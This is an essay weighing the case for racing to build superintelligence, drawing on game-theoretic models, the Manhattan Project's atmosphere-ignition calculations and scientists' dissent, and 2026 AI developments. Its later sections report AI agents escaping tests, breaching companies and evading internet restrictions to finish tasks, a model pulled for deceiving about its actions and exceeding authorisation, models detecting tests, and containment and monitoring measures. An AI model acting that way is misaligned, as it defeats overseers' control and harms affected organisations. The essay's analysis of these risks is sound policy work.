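People who think an agreement is hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. The numbers below are illustrative. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher is better.

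| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. Both race and get 1 each, when they would have gotten 10 each if both had held back.

Katzke and Futerman model the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma instead. In their version, a state that races alone gets a payoff of only 2, because it faces war, loss of control and the end of its own political system.

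| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A wants to hold back if B does, and races only if it expects B to race. Inspectors who can show A that B is holding back therefore remove A's reason to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence wouldn't stop A from racing, because A would get 12 points by racing and only 10 by holding back. An agreement there would also need to penalize a state that raced alone by more than two points, which would turn the game into a trust dilemma.

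The inspectors need not be perfect. The more each side prefers mutual restraint to a race, the less proof it needs that the other is holding back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better if p is greater than one in nine, or about 11 percent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 50 percent.

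It is hard to know which table is right, and leaders may disagree. A president who thinks American engineers can control a superintelligence might put the payoff from racing alone at 12, while one who doubts it might put it at 2. Inspection is enough only if the leaders of both countries think they are in a trust dilemma.

Another risk of inspection is that inspectors may learn military secrets unrelated to the agreement. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is easier to check than most military technology because satellites can already detect very large data centres. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could also help. Katzke and Futerman admit that checking would become harder if developers learned to train such a system across many small sites or with far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people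 build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, so an agreement of this kind would probably work only for a time.

### When a pause is in a country's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out the conditions under which each kind of game arises. In their model two states choose whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of the system, which harms both states. A state that pauses makes its work completely safe and may still win later. The choice depends on four quantities:

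- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, C, is a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how far luck can outweigh a lead. The higher it is, the less a state gains by racing.

The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states. It gives the value of C above which a state would pause.

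| W | σ | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, the states face a prisoner's dilemma and both race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. If it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause without an agreement. Between those two values, they face a trust dilemma. A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes pausing attractive even when losing control would do less harm.

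A lead can make the leader more careful and an agreement less likely. Suppose the values are those in the top row, C is 2, and one state would win 88 percent of the time if both behaved alike. The leader then pauses regardless of what the follower does. But the follower races, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Two equal states with the same C could have kept an agreement.

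Roussel and colleagues think agreement is becoming more plausible because governments and the public worry more about losing control. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern has not risen steadily. Their model leaves out third countries and lets each state choose only once. Its most generous assumption is that a pause removes all risk. If a paused state could still lose control later, pausing would be worth less. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025.

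### What a lead can buy

Aschenbrenner correctly argued that a developer with a long lead can more easily pause for safety. According to Rendall and colleagues, he also expected the United States to use its lead as bargaining power to negotiate an international safety regime. Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies relies on the same kind of bargaining power.

A 2024 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer niplav, *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. Niplav sampled many sets of values for how likely and how bad each outcome would be, and was surprised to find that racing usually did better than not racing. But campaigning for a joint international project did better than racing if it had at least a 20 percent chance of success. The result depends on guesses about how bad a Chinese victory would be.

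Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to refrain from attacking while the United States builds superintelligence, and then either to accept American terms or to be disarmed without unacceptable harm. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. Finally, they point to the Baruch Plan. The United States had a four-year lead and offered to share the benefits of atomic energy, but Stalin preferred to catch up.

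Being ahead in safety research is a better reason to work at the frontier. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues think countries would have the same reason to share methods of aligning AI, since none of them wants a rival to lose control. A careful developer could therefore make its competitors safer by publishing what it learned. It would need to understand advanced models, but not to reach superintelligence first.

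### Whether the safer companies sped up the others

OpenAI's founders wanted to keep Google from being first, but they gave Google a reason to hurry. By 2021 Google had conversational models that it was reluctant to release, partly because they made errors. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks Google's managers declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot in February 2023. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of OpenAI's partner Microsoft, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories.

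The effect also reached China, where Baidu presented its chatbot in March 2023 and dozens of companies followed. Chinese companies learned from OpenAI's product what customers would pay for, and OpenAI later argued that the democracies had to stay ahead of China.

Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022 to avoid speeding up the field. According to a 2023 account in the Atlantic, OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If that is right, Anthropic sped up a competitor despite holding back its own product. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and that July he announced xAI. Within about a year and a half, xAI had built one of the world's largest AI data centres and become another company for its competitors to keep up with.

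Some of this would have happened anyway. Google researchers had published the design behind modern language models in 2017, chips were improving, and another company would eventually have released a popular chatbot. OpenAI clearly made Google release products sooner and probably made it invest more, but the evidence that it sped up the underlying research is weaker, because Google already had capable models when ChatGPT appeared. Nobody has measured how much these changes shortened the time to AGI.

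The new companies also spread some good practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published rules linking stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within nine months. That is a benefit of having a careful company at the frontier. But a founder who applies the earlier test should count the faster race as part of the danger a new company adds. OpenAI's founders left it out of their published correspondence about whether to start.

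### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about these risks. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

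Bessent said on 10 November that the two leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, alongside a summit on 18 and 19 November, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

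As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He gave the example of an AI agent that broke into computers in the other country.

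Such a channel could prevent an accident from looking like an attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline for a similar reason in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. But it would not reveal whether either country was secretly building superintelligence, and they would need to know that to escape a trust dilemma. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that talks could still build some confidence. He thought the September agreement might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

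## Whether the danger lies in the builder or in the technology

An atomic bomb does nothing until its owner decides to use it. In 1940 it therefore mattered a great deal whether Britain or Germany would own one, and few people on the Allied side would have disputed the third premise, that it would be far worse for a rival to have the technology than for us to have it. The premise is weaker for a technology that may act against its owner, because the owner's good intentions would not then stop it from doing harm.

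Altman described two ways AI could go badly, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. People could lose control of the future to AI, or one person, company or country could use a very powerful AI to impose its views on everyone else. Who builds the system matters a great deal for the risk of concentrated power, but may matter very little for the risk of losing control.

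### Cities and wooden horses

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026), who had earlier studied Szilard's record, pictures several cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. With AI, she adds, we are fairly confident that there are agents of some sort inside, but not at all confident that they are loyal.

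Grace distinguishes how people behave from what is in their interest. AI developers are certainly hurrying, but it doesn't follow that hurrying is good for them. People use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss attempts at coordination, and both arguments assume that hurrying benefits those who do it. If the technology itself is dangerous, whoever builds it first is the first to be harmed.

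The comparison with the Trojan horse has limits. The Trojans did not build the horse, whereas AI developers build their systems and can test them. The danger also might not be confined to the country that builds the system. A system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would threaten Americans too, so the United States could not guarantee its safety by declining to build one. But a developer still needs evidence about what its own system would do, and a rival's haste does not provide that evidence.

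Katzke and Futerman explain how developers could lose control of a superintelligence. People have to launch a nuclear weapon, but much of a superintelligence's military value would come from its ability to act on its own. Its developers would have to specify its goals, which is difficult, and training might still leave it with somewhat different ones. A capable system with a harmless-looking goal might gather power, because power is useful for almost any goal. These risks don't depend on the developers' nationality or motives.

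### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The bomb scientists once faced a danger to everyone, including themselves. In July 1942 Oppenheimer met a small group of theorists at Berkeley, among them Hans Bethe, Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). They discussed a hydrogen bomb, which would work by fusing light nuclei. The year before, Fermi had suggested to Teller that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy isotope of hydrogen. At the meeting, Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air.

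Air is mostly nitrogen. If two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can react and release energy, which might heat the surrounding air until it reacted too. The fire could spread around the world, and hydrogen in the oceans might burn in the same way. Ord points out that a single test could have started such a fire before the project had faced any public scrutiny, and that a secret German test could have done the same. If Teller had been right, the Allies' best protection might have been to warn the German physicists, which was the opposite of Szilard's policy.

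Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory. Compton later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Teller told Web of Stories that Compton used the question as one of his main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate laboratory.

Bethe worked through the problem himself. In an interview with Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer were soon convinced. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Teller's first calculation contained unjustified assumptions, and quotes Bethe as saying he had never believed in the danger "from the first minute".

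Konopinski made a much fuller calculation at Los Alamos. The version he wrote with Cloyd Marvin and Teller dates from August 1946, 13 months after the first test, and the government kept it classified until 1973. Their argument before the test was probably similar, though it may not have been exactly the same.

Their report compares two rates. A fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy from nuclear reactions faster than it loses it. Most of the loss is radiation, which hot electrons give off as they swerve past nuclei, and air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes. The physicists could calculate the loss well. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger:

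- Two nuclei react every time they touch.
- Every reaction releases about a tenth as much energy as a fission.
- All of that energy stays where the reaction produced it.

Even so, the losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at around 100 billion degrees the losses were only a small multiple of the gains. But a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature, because fast particles would escape from a smaller one before reacting. Discover Magazine's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's estimate that such a bomb would have a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a larger ball, the radiation would also stop the reaction by taking extra energy from the electrons it struck, an effect Compton had discovered in the 1920s.

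The three men nevertheless could not exclude some less simple way for the air to burn, and they considered further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and the experimental basis poor. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory settled the question in 1979, finding that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Igniting the oceans would take 20 times as much deuterium as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

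### How the physicists judged the risk

The best-known figure for an acceptable risk comes from an interview Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. Discover Magazine gives his limit as about three chances in a million, above which he would have stopped the project. Horgan gives it as one in three million. Bethe objected that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all.

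Bethe was right about the physics, and Buck may have misreported the number, but a risk of three in a million is still a useful standard. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that risk of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations.

The scientists' confidence in July 1945 varied. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe worried only that a part he had helped design would fail. James Conant, a senior overseer of the project, was so surprised by how long the flash lasted that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. That October, Teller wrote to Fermi that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because in July they had extrapolated further from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison.

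Ord credits the scientists for taking the danger seriously and putting some of their best people on it. But he thinks they checked it under poor conditions, because secrecy ruled out outside review and the people judging whether the bomb was safe to build badly wanted it. He suggests the project could have asked one team to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to analyse the problem independently. He also doubts that a single nation, let alone a handful of scientists, had the right to decide for everyone.

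*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a one percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas nobody in 1945 asked the people who would bear the risk.

Ord's main reason for doubting the calculation is a later mistake by the same laboratory. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, Los Alamos scientists assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the hydrogen bomb would contribute no energy. It contributed more than the other isotope, and the explosion was about three times as large as predicted. Nielsen (2026) writes in *Which Future?* that the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation and caused deaths whose number is still disputed.

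A calculation is therefore only as reassuring as it is likely to be correct. Suppose it shows no risk but has a one percent chance of containing a serious error, and that if it does, the air has a one in a thousand chance of igniting. The total risk is then 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, about three times Compton's reported limit.

The comparison with Castle Bravo is somewhat harsh on the 1946 report. Castle Bravo's designers wrongly assumed that a reaction would not happen, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that nearly every possible reaction would. Ord's criticism applies better to the quick calculations the physicists relied on in the summer of 1942.

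### Whether anyone can do the same for AI

The physicist and AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark wants companies to make a similar calculation before they release a superintelligence. They would work out the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations*. Tegmark's own calculation put the chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90 percent, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

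Physicists could answer Teller's question because they knew which quantities mattered. They knew that energy is conserved, and they understood the electrical repulsion between nuclei. The main unknown was how often nitrogen nuclei would react when they collided, and the worst case was that they reacted every time. No known law sets a comparable limit on what a trained AI system will do, and any probability such as Tegmark's rests on assumptions about systems that do not yet exist. Some AI models can also detect when developers are testing them, so unlike nitrogen, they may behave differently during tests. OpenAI advises developers to track this ability.

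OpenAI has proposed a measure that could at least mark when new precautions are due. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next words in a text. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing a limit. But perplexity measures a model's ability rather than the danger it poses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.

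The nearest thing to the 1946 report is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. For example, an AI developer might claim that a model cannot reach the internet during training. The developer would divide this into smaller claims about the network, the software and the monitoring, and give evidence for each.

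OpenAI now prepares safety cases before some large runs of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. In September 2026 it published guidelines for this stage, covering alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they were hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

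OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on containment during training because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". OpenAI cuts the training computers off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These teams resemble the adversarial team that Ord thinks there should have been in 1942. But a failed escape is evidence only about the methods the models tried, whereas the 1946 calculation covered every temperature. OpenAI also reviews its own safety cases, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees the reviews.

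### What the incidents of 2026 showed

In 2026, several developers lost track of what their agents were doing. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs. In July, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had escaped from tests and breached three companies. In September, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

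These agents got around restrictions because doing so helped with the task, and none needed a hostile aim to do it. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, describes similar behaviour in an internal OpenAI model that had earlier disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI took the model offline to build better safeguards. thezvi praised the decision but argued that a company is "sitting on a time bomb" if it keeps patching each new misbehaviour without finding the underlying cause.

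The incidents are modest evidence about superintelligence. In each case the developer could still stop the system, and much of the damage came from faulty barriers that engineers can repair. But they count against the idea that a well-meaning builder is enough to prevent harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both present themselves as careful companies, and neither intended what happened. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on containment alone. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. That is fast for an engineer, though software can act much faster.

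### Whether a careful leader is safer

Developers reply that a careful company in front can use its lead to work on safety and set standards that others adopt. On this view, the danger depends partly on who builds the technology, because a careful company would at least check it for hidden flaws before releasing it.

The events of 2026 give the reply some support. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. Help Net Security reports that stricter security caused OpenAI significant costs and delays, and that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027.

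Competition has also worked against safety. In April 2025 OpenAI was giving safety testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine new models, after allowing six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One tester called this reckless. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tools and testing nearly finished models. Automation may explain part of the change, but probably not all of it, since the company was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI.

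When OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic could hold back its strongest new models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any incident. But in November it released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. So far the leading companies have used weeks of their lead for safety, while Aschenbrenner thought they might need six months.

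InfoCom reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. OpenAI now wants common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. This is reasonable, but OpenAI is conceding that a lead alone is not enough to let a company be careful. Altman and Brockman also argue that even a fully aligned system might escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, a careful leader would have to stop short of some level of ability, which would protect the world only if its competitors stopped too.

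### How the answer depends on the added risk

When L equals H, building passes the earlier test only if it lowers the rival's chance of being first by more than r, the risk our own project adds. The table reuses the illustrative figures for 1939, in which building lowers that chance by 0.2, which removes 20 units of danger.

| Value of r | Origin of the figure | Danger added | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
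| 0.000003 | Compton's reported limit | 0.0003 | Yes |
| 0.05 | The earlier example | 5 | Yes |
| 0.1 | Katzke and Futerman's example | 10 | Yes |
| 0.25 | The top of Amodei's range for AI going very badly | 25 | No |
| 0.9 | Tegmark's estimate | 90 | No |

Amodei and Tegmark estimated the danger from AI in general, so their figures overstate r if other developers would cause some of that danger anyway. Even without those two rows, AI differs greatly from the bomb. The physicists' r for igniting the atmosphere was so small that an error by a factor of 1,000 would not have changed the result. For AI, informed people's estimates fall on both sides of the dividing line, which is 0.2 here, and no calculation has narrowed the range.

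Whether L equals H also depends on who is judging. Katzke and Futerman note that a state concerned only with its own survival may regard conquest and human extinction as equally bad. Compton considered extinction far worse. If the project lowered the rival's chance of success by 0.2, his limit of a three-in-a-million risk makes sense only if the end of mankind would be about 67,000 times as bad as a Nazi bomb.

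The reply about careful leaders can be put in the same terms. Suppose loss of control is the only danger, and building makes us certain to be first. Let c be the chance that we would lose control of our system, and s the chance that the rival would lose control of its own. With q₀ as the chance that the rival builds first if we abstain, building makes the world safer only if:

**c < q₀s**

If the rival is certain to build, q₀ is 1, and a developer only has to be more careful than the rival. With s at 0.2, a developer with a 15 percent chance of losing control would pass. If the rival has only a 30 percent chance of building, the same developer fails, because c, its chance of losing control, would have to be below six percent. Anthropic's "calculated bet" assumes that powerful AI is coming regardless, which puts q₀ close to 1. The more doubtful that assumption is, the safer Anthropic's systems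 have to be to justify building them.

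## Whether the builders can stop when the reason is gone

The sixth premise of the build-first argument is that builders can stop or change course if their reason for building no longer holds. A developer who came to doubt that powerful AI was coming anyway, for example, would need to be able to stop building it. The Manhattan Project's scientists had a clear occasion to do so when Germany surrendered, ten weeks before the first test. Joseph Rotblat is the only one known to have left Los Alamos because the German threat had gone.

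### Rotblat's resignation

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British mission. In *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), he explained publicly for the first time why he had left. In a passage from that memoir, quoted in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), he recalled convincing himself that the Allies could stop Germany from using a bomb only by having one too and threatening to retaliate. He never imagined that they should use it, even against Germany. His reason for building the bomb would therefore disappear if there were no German bomb to deter.

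In March 1944 Rotblat was living with the Chadwicks when Groves came to dinner and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day to hold down the German army, and he felt that the Americans were betraying an ally. OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history, quotes Groves's remark directly, but Rotblat claimed to be sure only of its meaning in the memoir excerpt that the Nuclear Museum reprints as *Rotblat Account*.

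Rotblat stayed for another eight months. He told an interviewer in 1998 that he had seen on arrival how enormous the American effort was and doubted that Germany could match it, but that he could not rule out a German shortcut. In November Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb, and within days Rotblat asked to leave.

Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown thinks Rotblat was also under pressure to leave, as Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, and Groves did not want people who knew how to make a bomb to scatter around the world after the war. French scientists attached to the project wanted to go home and see Joliot-Curie, by then a known communist, and the quarrel over them gave Chadwick a reason to remove all non-British members from his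 team. But Wellerstein dates that quarrel to December 1944. If he is right, it probably did not prompt Rotblat's November request to leave, though it may explain why nobody tried to keep him.

The head of intelligence at Los Alamos then showed Chadwick a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. The file included dates and conversations that Rotblat could easily disprove, and the officer conceded that it was worthless. He still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Chadwick and Rotblat agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

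### Why the others stayed

Rotblat did not expect Groves to close the project when Germany was beaten, but he was puzzled that scientists who had joined mainly because of Germany carried on. In conversations before and long after he left, they most often gave curiosity as their reason. Those scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off the debate until the war was over. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared that saying so would hurt their careers.

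Rotblat thought even these people were a minority, and most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He can't have known this with much confidence, since he was forbidden to discuss the subject with his colleagues once he announced he was leaving.

Groves's biographer Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's article, wrote that Groves tried to limit the news about Germany to keep the scientists working. But one of Belfield's readers wrote that everyone at Los Alamos had the information Rotblat acted on. The scientists did not need a secret report to see that Germany was losing. According to the CERN Courier, it was also common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, yet few people in the laboratory asked whether they should continue.

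In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a secret memorandum that they might use the finished bomb against Japan. This was two months before American investigators in Strasbourg found proof that Germany had failed to build one. Fear of Germany had brought the scientists into the project, but it was only one of the government's reasons for building the bomb, so the government had no need to stop when that fear ended.

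The war with Japan also made stopping look disloyal. A physicist who walked out in May 1945 would have abandoned a weapon that might bring soldiers home, while his friends were working day and night to finish it. Robert Wilson, who led a division at Los Alamos, and Oppenheimer's brother Frank later described the project's momentum in the documentary *The Day After Trinity*. Wilson regretted that he had not even considered leaving when Germany surrendered.

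Staying on the project in the hope of influencing the outcome later was a poor plan. The scientists who waited for the test before joining the debate had three weeks until the bombing of Hiroshima.

### The Franck Report

The most organised dissent came from the project's Chicago laboratory, which had finished its most urgent work by 1945. That June, a committee of seven under James Franck, including Szilard and Seaborg, wrote a report for the government. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) explained that American scientists had pressed for the bomb mainly because they knew that German scientists were working on one and that Hitler's government would have no scruples about using it.

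The committee then asked how the United States could protect itself in an arms race. Secrecy would work for a few years at most, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940. Buying up the world's uranium would not work either, because the Soviet Union had a fifth of the earth's land and would almost certainly find its own. A larger stock of bombs might even invite an attack, because a rival afraid of falling behind would be tempted to strike first. Franck and his colleagues thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union took four.

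The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that if the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, nobody would trust it when it asked for a ban. For readers who thought a ban was hopeless and an arms race inevitable, the report argued that the United States should delay the start of the race for as long as possible. Other countries would hurry less if they did not know for certain that a bomb worked.

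Franck and his colleagues, the project's strongest internal critics, wanted to change how the government used the bomb but did not ask it to stop making bombs. They expected it to have a substantial stockpile in five or six years if no agreement came first, and they accepted that it might use the bomb on Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Gosling recounts that Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, four senior scientists who advised the government, rejected the proposal because they thought no technical demonstration would convince Japan to surrender. Army censors later inked out parts of the report, including a whole sentence right after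 a passage on the fear of Germany.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard turned to a petition. His first version, finished on 3 July 1945, asked President Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. He collected 59 signatures for it in Chicago (*Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*) and sent copies to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos on 4 July. In the covering letter, he reminded them that people everywhere condemned ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and argued that scientists who kept silent about the bomb would have less excuse (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*).

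He then softened the text to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first test. Szilard and 69 others wrote that until recently they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, against which the only defence might be a counterattack. "Today, with the defeat of Germany, this danger is averted." They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to consider his moral responsibilities in deciding. The signers ranged from Wigner, who had gone with Szilard to see Einstein in 1939, to a technician and several junior chemists. *Unexpected Opposition* counts 88 signatures, but the surviving document has 70.

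Oppenheimer stopped the petition from circulating at Los Alamos. Groves had the Chicago scientists polled, and only 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. Another 46 percent wanted a limited military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender. Officials reported that 87 percent favoured some military use, but that included the 26 percent who wanted a demonstration in America first and accepted military use only if Japan still refused to surrender.

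Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until 1 August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Belfield blames Byrnes for blocking the petition, but the museum's account is more convincing because it traces who held the petition at each step.

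On 4 July, Groves also wrote to Frederick Lindemann, who had once helped Szilard with his patent, to seek evidence against Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Officials later sorted the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the document, reasonably infers that they used the lists for retaliation.

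### Whether the scientists had any power

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* (2022) that the scientists had little power over such decisions. Szilard and Bohr had prestige, expert knowledge, good arguments and access to powerful people, but they still failed. Roosevelt even told Bohr that he agreed about approaching the Soviet Union, but a month later he and Churchill decided in a secret memorandum to tell the Soviets nothing and to have Bohr watched. Burja and Lerangis conclude that a person who wants to affect decisions reliably has to be the one who makes them.

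Belfield thinks the scientists gave up power they had. In his replies to readers of *Are you really in a race?*, he points to several moments in 1945 when they could have threatened to leave to influence how the government used the bomb and what it told the public. He finds it striking that only Rotblat resigned. The only person Ellsberg could find who left the hydrogen bomb programme was his own father, a factory designer, who also kept his reasons secret.

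These views can be reconciled. Szilard and Bohr tried to persuade people who were free to ignore them, and Burja and Lerangis are right that this gave them little power. Belfield is writing about labour that the government needed. If the leading implosion specialists had all left Los Alamos in November 1944, they would almost certainly have delayed the plutonium bomb, and Truman might have had to face the question without a finished one. But Rotblat's departure alone delayed nothing, and the order to keep quiet stopped him from persuading others to join him.

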